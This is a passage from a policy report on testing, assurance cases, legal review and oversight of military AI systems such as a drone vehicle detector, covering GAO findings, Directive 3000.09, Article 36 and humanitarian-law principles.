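GAO found that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Working Council, where the services are supposed to solve problems with responsible AI together, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, the Air Force had trouble obtaining practices from other parts of the Pentagon while it built its own oversight structure. The council has met since, but it has no charter setting how often it should meet. It is supported by a division of CDAO, the Pentagon's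 central AI office. That division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 and did not expect to fill the rest. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished.

The Pentagon agreed with GAO's two recommendations, which were to write a charter and deal with the staff shortage. According to Eisner, it had done neither by 22 October 2026.

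### The Pentagon's case for speed

Hegseth argues that delay also causes deaths. In his January 2026 AI strategy, he called for an "AI-first" force, set new timelines and told officials to measure how AI affects missions. In a speech that month, he said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He had already announced in November 2025 that he meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", which meant accepting more failed programmes so that troops would not have to fight with old equipment.

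He has reason to be impatient. GAO found in June 2025 that 79 major programmes were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version, up from ten years for a similar group in 2019. An AI model that took 12 years to arrive would be useless. Suppose a soldier in the brigade watching video finds 70 per cent of military vehicles and would find 85 per cent with the detector's help. If 200 such vehicles pass each month, every month of delay means 30 more missed vehicles. But the 85 per cent is itself a test result. If the detector performs much worse in that district, fielding it early could leave the brigade worse off, and finding that out would require a test.

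Responsible Statecraft reports that independent assessments have found operational testing does not cause undue delay or expense. Programmes often attribute delays to problems discovered in testing, but those problems existed before the test and would usually appear in the field if the test were skipped.

Hegseth also expected to save $300 million a year, which is a lot for a test office but only 0.02 per cent of the $1.5 trillion defence budget that the Pentagon proposed for 2027. Warren and Norcross complained that the Pentagon had provided no analysis to justify the reorganisation, and asked who had calculated the savings.

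His claim that DOT&E duplicated other work is probably true in part, since the services have their own test agencies. But an independent check is meant to duplicate some work. Suppose a service agency would find 90 of every 100 serious faults, and DOT&E would find five of the remaining ten. Reviewers looking for overlap might reasonably consider the office redundant, but abolishing it would double the number of faults that reach troops, from five to ten. Before making the cuts, the Pentagon could have checked whether DOT&E actually performed that well by comparing its past findings with those of the services.

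According to GAO, the January strategy also changed the Pentagon's definition of responsible AI to include using models free from suppliers' restrictions that could limit lawful military uses. This settles who decides how to use a model, the issue in the dispute with Anthropic, but gives testers no new evidence about whether the model works.

### Testing earlier instead of less

GAO agrees with Hegseth that weapons programmes take too long, but proposes a different remedy. In December 2025, it made 13 recommendations to the Pentagon and the services. It wants testers to help shape a programme's acquisition strategy, users to give feedback throughout, and programmes to test in repeated short rounds with digital twins instead of leaving most testing until the end.

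Testing early finds faults while they are easier to correct. If soldiers try an early version of the detector in its third month and notice that it misses pickups, the developer can collect new images before anyone has fitted the model to the drone. If they notice in the thirtieth month, the developer has to retrain the model, compress it again and repeat the flight tests. AI programmes have to test repeatedly anyway because they retrain their models.

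The Pentagon agreed with seven of the recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Warren and Norcross wrote in August 2026 that neither the Pentagon nor the services had yet addressed any of the 13.

In its *2025 Annual Report*, DOT&E similarly promises to overhaul test policy and to use data from a programme's whole life, including the contractor's own tests, developmental tests and the use of early versions in the field. It also wants to build diagnostic tools into software. Reusing earlier data could save many test flights. If 200 of the contractor's trials used the same model under well-recorded conditions, the government need not repeat all of them.

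Using contractors' data and involving testers during development can mean some loss of independence. A contractor chooses which conditions to test and may report results only for its best version, so someone has to check how it produced its data before combining them with the government's. Testers who spend two years advising a programme may also find it hard to fail the system it produces. One safeguard is to have some testers work with the developer and others evaluate the finished model on images the developer has never seen. This takes more people than using one team for both, and DOT&E has far fewer staff than it used to.

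Congress has tried to protect the office's resources. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Secretary of Defense to request enough money each year for DOT&E to carry out its legal duties, and to provide for outside research support. Warren and Norcross argue that GAO's findings show the Pentagon is not meeting this requirement. Responsible Statecraft reports that the administration has proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal 2027.

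The same act requires an assessment framework for AI. A common framework could make it easier to compare results across the services, if it comes with staff who can apply it and contracts that give them access to the models. CDAO is short of people for this work and has also moved down the hierarchy. Until August 2025 it reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense, but it now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose main job is developing new technology. The move could bring AI specialists closer to the engineers who build and test systems, but it also puts the official who oversees AI policy under one whose success depends partly on getting new systems into use.

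## How does test evidence support a decision to field a system?

After testing, the fielding authority for the vehicle detector has a recall figure, a false positive rate, a report on the operators and a list of faults. These describe what happened in tests, but the decision depends on what will happen in the brigade's district, so someone has to argue from the test results to what can be expected there. Richard and colleagues point out that the official who decides usually sits outside the test organisation and weighs the evidence against operational need, cost and schedule. The argument therefore has to make sense to someone who did not run the tests.

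### An assurance case for the vehicle detector

An assurance case is a written argument made up of claims about the system, the evidence for each claim, and an explanation of why the evidence supports it. A good one also records any remaining doubt. Engineers have long written a version limited to safety, called a safety case, for aircraft, nuclear plants and oil platforms.

The top claim might be that the detector is acceptable for use in this district, between April and October, by day and at dusk, to point out vehicles to a trained operator, who checks each one. Four sub-claims support it.

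| Sub-claim | Evidence | Why the evidence should apply in the field | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector finds at least 90% of listed military vehicles | It missed 42 in 600 independent sightings | Test flights covered the district's roads, light and weather | The armed group may change vehicles |
| It flags no more than 5% of civilian vehicles | It flagged 80 of 2,000 | Testers filmed ordinary traffic on the same roads | Only 12 of the 2,000 were surplus army trucks |
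| Operators reject at least 70% of false boxes | Twenty soldiers rejected 80% of planted ones, give or take eight points | They were ordinary soldiers using the real screen | Nobody was shooting at them |
| If the enemy changes its vehicles or camouflage, the brigade will notice within a month | None | No test bears on it | The brigade may stop looking |

The first three sub-claims hold by a small margin. No test before fielding could support the fourth, because it concerns the enemy's future choices and the habits of a unit that does not have the detector yet. Omitting it would make the case look stronger, but the first sub-claim would then hold only while the enemy kept its present vehicles. If the fourth is included, the fielding authority can see that part of the case depends on a promise from the brigade, and can ask how the brigade will keep it.

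Confidence in the top claim can also be lower than confidence in any of its parts. If the fielding authority is 95 per cent sure of each of the four sub-claims, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent.

### Good evidence with a weak argument

Suppose the programme office uses the second and third sub-claims to estimate how many civilian vehicles the brigade will report as military. Out of 1,000 civilian vehicles, the detector flags at most 50. Operators reject 70 per cent of those, so no more than 15 reach the commander.

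But the testers had planted their false boxes on hay bales and sheds, which soldiers reject easily. In the district, most of the detector's false boxes fall on canvas-covered lorries, and soldiers reject only a fifth of those, so 40 of the 50 flagged vehicles reach the commander.

Both tests were conducted honestly and produced correct results. The mistake was to assume, without writing it down, that the planted boxes resembled the real ones. Recruiting another 100 soldiers to look at hay bales would reduce the margin of error without making the estimate more accurate. Richard and colleagues consider this kind of unexamined assumption the main danger with agentic systems, where a programme can satisfy every process requirement without anyone examining whether the test results apply in the field.

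A reviewer can look for such gaps by asking at each step what would make the claim false even if the evidence were true. Engineers call the answer a defeater. One defeater here would be that the real false boxes are harder to reject than the planted ones. Testers could check this in a day by showing the soldiers false boxes from the flight tests.

### AMLAS, JSP 936 and NATO

The best-known method for building such a case for a learned model is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which researchers at the University of York published in 2021. In the first of its six stages, developers work out which of the system's safety requirements the model must meet. They then turn these into requirements for the model itself, such as a minimum recall at a given distance. In the remaining four stages, they justify the data, the training, the verification of the model,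 and its installation in the system. Each stage has a template for its argument, and the six arguments together form a safety case for the model.

Under AMLAS, the vehicle detector's developer would have to explain why 20,000 images from two desert ranges are enough. AMLAS sets no pass marks, so a reviewer still has to judge the explanation. It also takes the system's safety requirements as given. If the brigade forgot to mention pickups, a developer could complete all six stages and still deliver a detector that misses them. York later published a companion method for the whole autonomous system, which covers more of the work of setting those requirements.

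The British Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936, Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) sets rules for all British defence projects that include AI, and separates what teams "must" do from what they "should" do. A team must analyse the hazards that AI introduces, report new ones to the people responsible for the safety of the whole system, and keep separate data for training, testing and verification. A separate team uses the verification data to check the model. Where possible, those data should come from a separate collection and include cases on and beyond the edge of the operating envelope.

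The ministry acknowledges that learned models need a different kind of argument. Engineers normally trace each requirement to the code that meets it, and back again. In machine learning they often can't, because no line of code corresponds to "find trucks at dusk". The team must instead demonstrate that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent. For major and higher-risk systems, the ministry also sees a need for a recorded argument about why AI is a better choice than another approach. This is useful because a fielding authority is always choosing between the detector and an alternative.

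It is harder to judge how far British teams follow these rules. In a cover note, the ministry calls them an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many supporting tools do not exist yet. It tells teams that fall short to understand the risk and plan how they will comply. Every major organisation in the ministry has since appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The law firm Burges Salmon describes a newer ministry handbook that follows the life of a system and explains how suppliers should produce evidence and assurance.

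When the UK Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936 in November 2024, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was still developing a standard for certifying responsible AI. A common standard would matter most when one ally wants to use another's model. Until one exists, a British officer who receives an American detector must be satisfied that it meets British policy, which is difficult without access to the American test data.

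*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes a process for the Pentagon that is built on explicit claims and has three phases: preparing for assurance, establishing it and maintaining it. Its stated aim is speed as well as rigour, because uncertainty about testing and requirements has slowed adoption. A well-maintained assurance case could help by reducing repeat testing. When the developer retrains the detector to recognise pickups, the team can see which sub-claims the change affects and repeat only the tests that support them.

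### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry and concluded in the Nimrod Review (2009) that fuel had most likely reached a hot-air duct in a part of the aircraft with no fire protection.

The Nimrod's manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared a safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case was meant to find dangers like this one. But BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified without telling the Ministry, and the people involved misjudged the risk from the duct. They had assumed from the start that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service was safe, so they treated the safety case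 as paperwork to confirm it. Haddon-Cave found that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft.

The Nimrod's long service was evidence only about the past. Engineers had added refuelling equipment and a hotter air system over the years, and nobody had properly examined how the changes worked together. People could make the same mistake with a detector that has flown for two years without a complaint if they still rely on that record after its third retraining.

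Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that a team that has to show a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She wanted engineers to start from the ways a system could cause harm. Civilian work on AI has also raised practical objections to assurance cases. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports discussions about industrial machinery in which the first problem was a lack of objective criteria, so two auditors could reach different verdicts on the same case. Auditors also need expertise in both safety and data science, and suppliers may want to hide the parts of the case that describe their own product.

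Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have them written largely by the people who operate the aircraft. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would assume the aircraft was safe. In 2010 the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority as a regulator separate from the teams that buy and fly aircraft, and it made named senior officers, called duty holders, personally accountable for risks to life. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 approach requires those writing a safety case to search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and record how they dealt with each one. This partly answers Leveson's criticism.

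These are sensible reforms, though there is little direct evidence on whether assurance cases reduce accidents. The effect is hard to isolate because organisations that write careful cases are probably careful in other ways too. One practical sign that a case is useful is that writing it leads the team to change something, such as filming 200 more trucks after noticing that its test included only 12, all army surplus. The fielding authority has reason to worry if the team finishes the document a week before the fielding decision and changes nothing as a result.

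### AI readiness levels

Some officials want a shorter answer than an assurance case, such as a technology readiness level. These levels, which NASA developed and the Pentagon adopted, run from 1 for basic principles to 9 for a system proven in operation. A detector that works on a prototype drone in the field would be at about level 7.

Browne and Bailey (2025) argue in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that an AI model can reach technology readiness level 7 and still fail on inputs unlike its training data, because the levels don't account for data quality, transparency or operators' trust. They propose keeping staged milestones and adding five criteria that a system must meet before it advances: alignment, justified confidence, governance, data readiness and human readiness. Alignment means that the system stays within the commander's intent and rules. Justified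 confidence means that test results are good enough for the risk. Governance covers oversight, control of model versions and a way to switch the system off.

Gates are useful because a high score on one criterion can't make up for a failure on another. If the detector has excellent recall but the brigade has had no training, the average of the five scores might be acceptable, but the system would still fail the human readiness gate.

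Browne and Bailey largely do not specify how well a system must perform to pass. They acknowledge that deciding what counts as aligned enough is partly a normative judgement, and that formal governance can turn into box-checking. They would also let a system enter service with one criterion only partly met if the need is urgent and leaders know about the shortfall. That exception is realistic, but a programme manager in a hurry could easily use it to field a system that falls short.

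In 2022, Alexander Lavin and colleagues published a different scale for machine learning that runs from first principles to deployment, with a review at each level. Its most useful feature is that it formally allows a project to return to an earlier level, for example when a problem in the field is traced to the data. It describes developers' work better than Browne and Bailey do, but it covers fewer of a commander's concerns.

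A single level omits the conditions under which it applies. The vehicle detector could be rated 8 for the district in summer and 4 under snow. A level may help an official who has to compare 50 programmes quickly, but the person who fields one of them needs the argument for the rating.

### When testing cannot support the claim

For the fourth sub-claim, and for very rare failures, a programme has to rely on other measures. The easiest is to restrict use. If no test covered snow, the brigade can ground the detector from November to March, or use it only to find vehicles and forbid strikes based on its output alone. Restricting use requires evidence that soldiers obey the limit, but no extra evidence about the model.

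A runtime monitor is a separate program that watches the AI while it works and hands control to a simpler system when conditions look wrong. US Air Force F-16s have carried a system of this kind since 2014, though it watches the pilot instead of an AI. It predicts the aircraft's path, and if the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot does not react, it rolls the wings level and climbs.

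For the detector, the backup would be the operator watching the video without boxes. Suppose the detector misses 7 per cent of military vehicles in familiar scenes and 50 per cent in unfamiliar ones, and that a fifth of the vehicles are in unfamiliar scenes. It then misses 15.6 per cent overall. Suppose also that an operator working alone misses 30 per cent in both kinds of scene, and that the monitor switches the boxes off in 80 per cent of unfamiliar scenes and, wrongly, in 5 per cent of familiar ones. With the monitor, the share missed falls to 13.3 per cent. If the operator alone missed half the vehicles, the share missed with the monitor would be 17.3 per cent, and the brigade would be better off without it. Testers therefore have to measure the backup as well as the AI, and they need to practise the handover.

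Monitors are more powerful where a simple rule can prevent the harm. Suppose an armed drone chooses its own targets, and a small hand-written program blocks any strike outside an authorised area. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby showed in 2012 that, under certain assumptions about independence, engineers can multiply two numbers of different kinds:

P(strike outside the area) ≤ P(AI orders one) × P(the checking program has a fault)

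If 2,995 trial missions without an error show that the AI orders such a strike less than once in 1,000 missions, and engineers are 99 per cent sure that the checker is free of faults, the bound is 1 in 100,000. Showing that by testing alone would take about 300,000 missions. The 99 per cent is a judgement, but a reasonable one for a program short enough to read and prove correct. That judgement must also cover the equipment the checker relies on, since an enemy who jams or fakes the drone's position signal could defeat it. A checker can only enforce rules about what it can sense. It can compare coordinates with a map, but to enforce a rule against striking civilians it would need a program that recognises them, which would bring back the original problem.

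Introducing a system in stages limits the harm from faults that nobody predicted. If a serious error occurs once in 500 missions, a company that flies 100 missions in the first stage has only an 18 per cent chance of seeing it. The first stage will reveal common faults and miss most rare ones, but it exposes fewer people to them than fielding the system to the whole brigade at once.

Monitoring in service can support the fourth sub-claim directly. Each month, an analyst could search video without the boxes until they have found 100 military vehicles, then count how many the detector also found. Suppose the brigade stops using the detector if it missed 13 or more. If recall is still 93 per cent and the sightings are independent, chance alone will trigger a stop in about 2 per cent of months. If recall has fallen to 80 per cent, the monthly check will trigger a stop about 97 per cent of the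 time. A smaller drop, to 88 per cent, would go unnoticed in more than half of the checks.

A single detailed incident report can give testers a scene that was missing from their data. Soldiers can reveal more of these gaps by also reporting near misses, such as when a system draws a box around a school bus and the operator rejects it. A draft defence bill from the US Senate Armed Services Committee would set up a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The number of reports is a poor measure of how often errors happen, because a unit that fears blame will report fewer of them.

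Test evidence goes out of date. Richard and colleagues want agentic systems to have defined expiry conditions and a named owner for the remaining doubt, which would work just as well for the detector. Its test results could expire on a set date, such as the end of October, after an event, such as a new camera, or when a measurement crosses a threshold, as in the monthly check. The detector would then stay out of use until someone renewed the evidence. This changes the default, because under an ordinary retest rule a system usually keeps running while people discuss whether a change was large enough to matter.

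### Directive 3000.09

Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a military service cannot decide alone to field certain autonomous weapons. Three senior officials must approve them before formal development and again before fielding. A weapon counts as autonomous if, once switched on, it can pick and attack targets by itself, even if an operator can override it.

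| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Testing | Plans to establish reliability under realistic conditions, including enemy action | Tests that have assessed it, and have shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
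| Human judgement | A design that allows appropriate levels of it | Training, screens and procedures shown to allow it |
| Monitoring | Not among the listed checks | A regime to detect changes in environment, data and use |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

The legal publication Lawfare points out that the directive only adds a level of scrutiny and neither prohibits nor allows any particular type of weapon, although people often think it bans some.

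An approved weapon needs both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that it falls outside what the officials approved. Someone has to decide whether a change is large enough to require this.

The vehicle detector falls outside the directive because its drone is unarmed. If the brigade armed the drone but an operator still selected each target, the weapon would count as semi-autonomous. The directive's testing rules would then apply whichever acquisition route the programme took, but the weapon would not need senior review. The three officials would have to approve the drone only if it could select and attack vehicles by itself. The Department also exempts some autonomous weapons from this review, such as a supervised gun that defends a crewed ship against incoming missiles. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy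 secretary of defense can waive the review.

The directive requires evidence that gives "sufficient confidence" that the system works as expected and that failures are at acceptable levels, but it sets no number for either. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. A single threshold for every weapon would make little sense, but without any public thresholds, outsiders cannot tell whether the officials are strict. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has said little about how it applies the review to specific weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) had already called for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers.

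In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) of 5 June, President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. He also called for standard TEVV methods for national security AI to be submitted within 120 days. As of early December, the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version of the directive.

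A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth that a rushed update might compress testing and weaken the reviews. Besides making a humanitarian argument, he warned that if an American autonomous weapon killed civilians in an allied country, that country might close its bases to American forces, and an enemy who knew this could try to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. The memorandum does call for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable and controllable, but it also calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Which of these aims shapes the new directive will depend on which barriers its drafters consider unnecessary.

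CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* supports the annual review but proposes a wider definition, so that the directive covers software that selects targets and directs weapons as well as the drone or missile itself. This would close a gap, since one program may command hundreds of drones. The wider definition would still exclude the vehicle detector and any planning tool whose suggestions a person approves, however quickly, because it keeps the condition that no operator intervenes.

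The Senate committee's draft bill would write the existing review into law, making it harder for a defense secretary to weaken. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would also make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that these weapons work against adaptive enemies, despite the deep cut proposed for that office's budget.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

For most American systems, who signs off on a risk depends on its level. Under the Pentagon's safety rules, a programme manager can accept low and medium risks, a more senior acquisition executive accepts serious ones, and the head of acquisition for the service accepts high ones. A representative of the users must also agree to serious and high risks.

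If the programme treats a mistaken strike caused by the detector as an accident that can kill, the example scale in the military's system safety standard rates the risk as high at a probability of one in 1,000 or more, serious between that and one in a million, and medium below one in a million. By the rule of three, testers would need about 3,000 trials without an error to move the risk from high to serious, and about three million to move it to medium. With a few hundred trials, who signs depends mostly on the argument in the assurance case. A programme manager who would rather not send the decision to someone more senior has a reason to make that argument sound stronger than it is, so someone outside the programme should check it.

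Responsibility continues after that signature. Under Directive 3000.09, commanders must use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing and certification. A commander who uses one in untested conditions is making a new decision that the original approval does not cover. Officers also change posts every few years, and whoever accepted the risk of the detector in April may be elsewhere when the evidence expires in October. The case should therefore assign the monthly check to a post in the brigade, and the next holder of that post must be told about it.

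## Can testing show that a system will be used lawfully?

Before an armed force fields a weapon, lawyers have to decide whether soldiers can use it lawfully, and they depend on testers for many of the facts. The lawyers mainly apply international humanitarian law, the rules that protect people in war and limit how armed forces fight. Those rules bind states and people, not machines, so no test can show that the vehicle detector itself obeys the law. A test can at most show that a commander who uses the detector in certain conditions will be able to obey the law.

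### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires each member state to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare at every stage from early study to entry into service. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit their use "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out reviews. The United States and Israel have not joined but do review weapons, which the United States does as a matter of policy. Buchan thinks every state has at least a narrower duty to review weapons before fielding them, because the Geneva Conventions oblige states to "ensure respect" for humanitarian law.

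A state that buys a weapon has to review it even if the seller has already done so. If a British brigade received the American detector, Britain would therefore have to review it, provided Article 36 applies. The detector is not a weapon, but Article 36 also covers means of warfare, which lawyers usually define as equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack. Buchan includes software that helps people identify targets, even if a person makes the final decision, and the detector qualifies on that reading. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so an American service might field the same detector without a legal review.

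Reviewers first check whether a specific rule bans or restricts the weapon, as one treaty does for blinding lasers, and then apply the general rules. They judge the weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, 2006), written for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), lists the test evidence reviewers need, including the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, the weapon's failure rates, the area it covers, and whether soldiers can confine its effects to the target. Neither the guide nor Article 36 sets an acceptable failure rate.

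A reviewer can approve a system with conditions. Buchan gives the example of an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun that chooses its own targets. In tests it distinguishes well between combatants and civilians at low speed, on stable terrain and in good weather, but much less well at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist that limits the vehicle to the first set of conditions. The checklist is the legal counterpart of an operating envelope and has the same weakness, which is that someone has to notice when conditions change.

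### Why one review is not enough

Engineers can measure the blast of an artillery shell this year and expect much the same blast from a shell of the same design in ten years' time. But the behaviour of a machine-learning detector depends on its training data, on where soldiers use it and on every update.

Buchan describes four ways in which AI makes a review harder. Developers may be unable to explain a good test result, so lawful behaviour in the test could be "more luck than judgement". The training data may be incomplete or biased. Some systems continue to learn after fielding, and an enemy can tamper with a system or deceive it. If the model is fixed and conditions stay the same, luck is the smallest of these problems, because a detector with a reliability much below 99.9 per cent is very unlikely to pass 2,995 independent trials by chance. The lack of an explanation matters more when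 conditions change, because nobody can say whether the features the detector relied on will still be there.

Lawyers disagree about when a state has to repeat a weapon's legal review. Australia's official guide extends reviews of autonomous weapons throughout their service. Buchan thinks Article 36 requires a new review only after a material change. He counts modifying defensive software so that it can attack enemy networks as a material change, but not making a drone lighter to save fuel.

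An average error rate can hide a material change in a learned model. Suppose 40,000 civilian vehicles use the district's roads, including 2,000 pickups. The old detector flagged 1 per cent of civilian pickups, and the version retrained to find armed pickups flags 9 per cent. The number of civilian pickups flagged rises from 20 to 180, but the overall false positive rate rises only from 5 to 5.4 per cent. A reviewer who sees only the overall rate could reasonably conclude that nothing important has changed.

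If the armed group sells its pickups to farmers, the detector does not change, so no fresh review is due on a narrow reading of "new", even though the old conclusions about expected use no longer hold. Australia's approach handles this case better, but it requires a steady supply of field test results and enough lawyers who can interpret them. An expiry date on the test evidence could serve the same purpose at less cost, if the legal approval expired with it.

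### Distinction

The principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or capturing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Testers can measure how often a detector recognises types of vehicle. This measurement helps with assessing an object's nature, but is much less useful for assessing its use.

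| Vehicle | Detector's label | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy tank advancing on the brigade | Tank (correct) | Military objective by nature |
| Surplus army truck carrying a farmer's onions | Army truck (correct) | Civilian object |
| Pickup taking fighters to the front | Pickup (correct) | Military objective while they use it this way |
| The same pickup taking children to school a week later | Pickup (correct) | Civilian object |
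| Army truck carrying only wounded soldiers, marked with a red cross | Army truck (correct) | Protected medical transport |

The detector is right in every row, but an attack would be unlawful in three of them. Adding labels such as "armed" or "marked with a red cross" would help, and testers could measure how accurately the detector applies them. But no camera can show whether a man loading a pickup works for the armed group or for a grocer. If there is doubt about an object that normally serves civilians, the Protocol requires the attacker to presume it is civilian.

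ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) considers an attack indiscriminate if the user activates an autonomous weapon where civilian vehicles "could reasonably be expected to trigger" strikes. Suppose the brigade arms its drone and lets the software attack whatever it classifies as military. If 1,000 civilian vehicles pass and the false positive rate is 5 per cent, the brigade should expect to strike about 50 of them, which is plainly unlawful. At a rate of one in 100,000, it should expect 0.01 strikes. The threshold at which a user should reasonably expect a strike lies somewhere between those figures. Testers can estimate the expected number of strikes, but lawyers have to set the threshold, and they have not agreed on one.

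Testing is harder still for attacks on people, because soldiers who are surrendering or badly wounded are protected, and a soldier's status can change within seconds. The ICRC points out that some states treat a white flag as surrender and others only as a wish to negotiate. Testers could film actors surrendering in 299 different ways and find that the software recognises them all. The result would apply to surrenders like those the testers thought of, but perhaps not to a soldier in pain who crawls towards the enemy for help.

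### Proportionality

Even an attack on a military objective is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Testers can supply much of the estimate of harm. Suppose trials show that a missile's fragments are deadly up to 20 metres from the impact, and that 95 of every 100 land within five metres of the aim point. If the target is a truck, people more than 25 metres from it are outside the deadly area in at least 95 per cent of strikes, while 12 people at a bus stop ten metres away will probably die. Testers can also measure how often software fails to detect people in video, such as those standing under a roof.

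An attacker's estimate of civilian harm must include indirect harm that the attacker can reasonably foresee. If a missile is aimed at a truck parked beside a power line that serves a hospital, test results can help estimate the chance that the missile will cut the line, but not the harm to patients if the hospital loses power.

No test can measure the military advantage against which expected civilian harm is weighed. A truck may be worth a great deal to the enemy if it is carrying ammunition to an assault planned for tonight, and almost nothing if it is empty. States also disagree about how much of an operation to count. Several assess the advantage of an attack as a whole, so destroying one radar may count as part of disabling an air defence network. Even with estimates of both harm and advantage, no formula converts deaths at a bus stop into units of military advantage, and two conscientious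 commanders could disagree about the same strike.

A commander using an autonomous weapon must make this judgement before knowing what the weapon will strike. The ICRC wants users to be sure, when they activate the weapon, that every possible strike will be lawful throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active. If the armed drone circles for three hours above a road where a market opens at nine, a judgement that was sound at eight may be wrong by half past nine. Shortening the flight to 30 minutes would do more to keep that judgement valid than improving the detector's recall.

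A system can score perfectly in tests and still pose a high risk to civilians. Buchan discusses Where's Daddy?, a system that Israel has used in Gaza to track people to their homes. The better it works, the more often it gives commanders targets who are near their families and neighbours. Buchan would have the legal review warn of this risk and require commanders, before each attack, to estimate the harm carefully and consider waiting or using a smaller weapon.

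### Precautions

Commanders must also take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. They must verify the target as far as practicable, choose weapons and timing that reduce harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and stop an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

Tests are more useful for precautions than for proportionality, because many precautions depend on equipment and time. Suppose the armed drone's missile strikes eight seconds after the software selects a vehicle. If an operator typically needs six seconds to spot a mistake and press the stop button, and the radio link adds three, the order will usually arrive too late. A test that measures these delays can show that the drone's nominal human supervision seldom works.

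Someone still has to judge whether a precaution was feasible in a particular attack. A commander might be able to watch a truck for another 20 minutes on a quiet afternoon, but not while it is bringing a rocket launcher into range of a town. The ICRC adds that a safety feature does not by itself satisfy the duty to take feasible precautions. If another available weapon would let a person intervene and so reduce harm, the rules may require the commander to use that one.

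Test results also affect what a commander can reasonably claim not to have known. The law judges decisions by the information reasonably available at the time. A commander who orders a strike on a lorry without a second look is in a weaker legal position if they had a report showing that the detector confuses canvas-covered lorries with army trucks. The report therefore has to reach the unit as well as the reviewers.

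### The case for banning unpredictable weapons

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and to places without civilians. It also wants limits on how long, how widely and how often they strike, and wants a person to be able to intervene. It argues that a user who cannot foresee a weapon's effects is much like someone firing blind, and the law already forbids weapons that nobody can aim at a specific military objective. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly called for both prohibitions, according to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

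The argument is strongest for weapons that keep learning during an attack, because the system that strikes is no longer the one that testers examined. It is less conclusive for fixed models. The ICRC doubts that a commander could lawfully direct a complex drone swarm if its behaviour were predictable only as a set of probabilities. But artillery is also predictable only in that sense, since gunners know how widely shells scatter but not where the next one will land.

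The better reason for caution is that a learned model's errors, unlike the scatter of shells, cluster in particular scenes, can jump when a sensor changes, and can be provoked by an enemy. The US Air Force program that was right about a quarter of the time while reporting 90 per cent confidence would have misled any commander who relied on that figure. Testers can predict the behaviour of a warship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles much better, because it meets a narrow range of objects. The evidence on predictability therefore supports the ICRC's proposed limits on targets and places at least as much as its proposed ban on a category of weapon. The ban would also need a test for "sufficiently", or two states could examine the same weapon and reach opposite conclusions in good faith.

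### The case for testing and review

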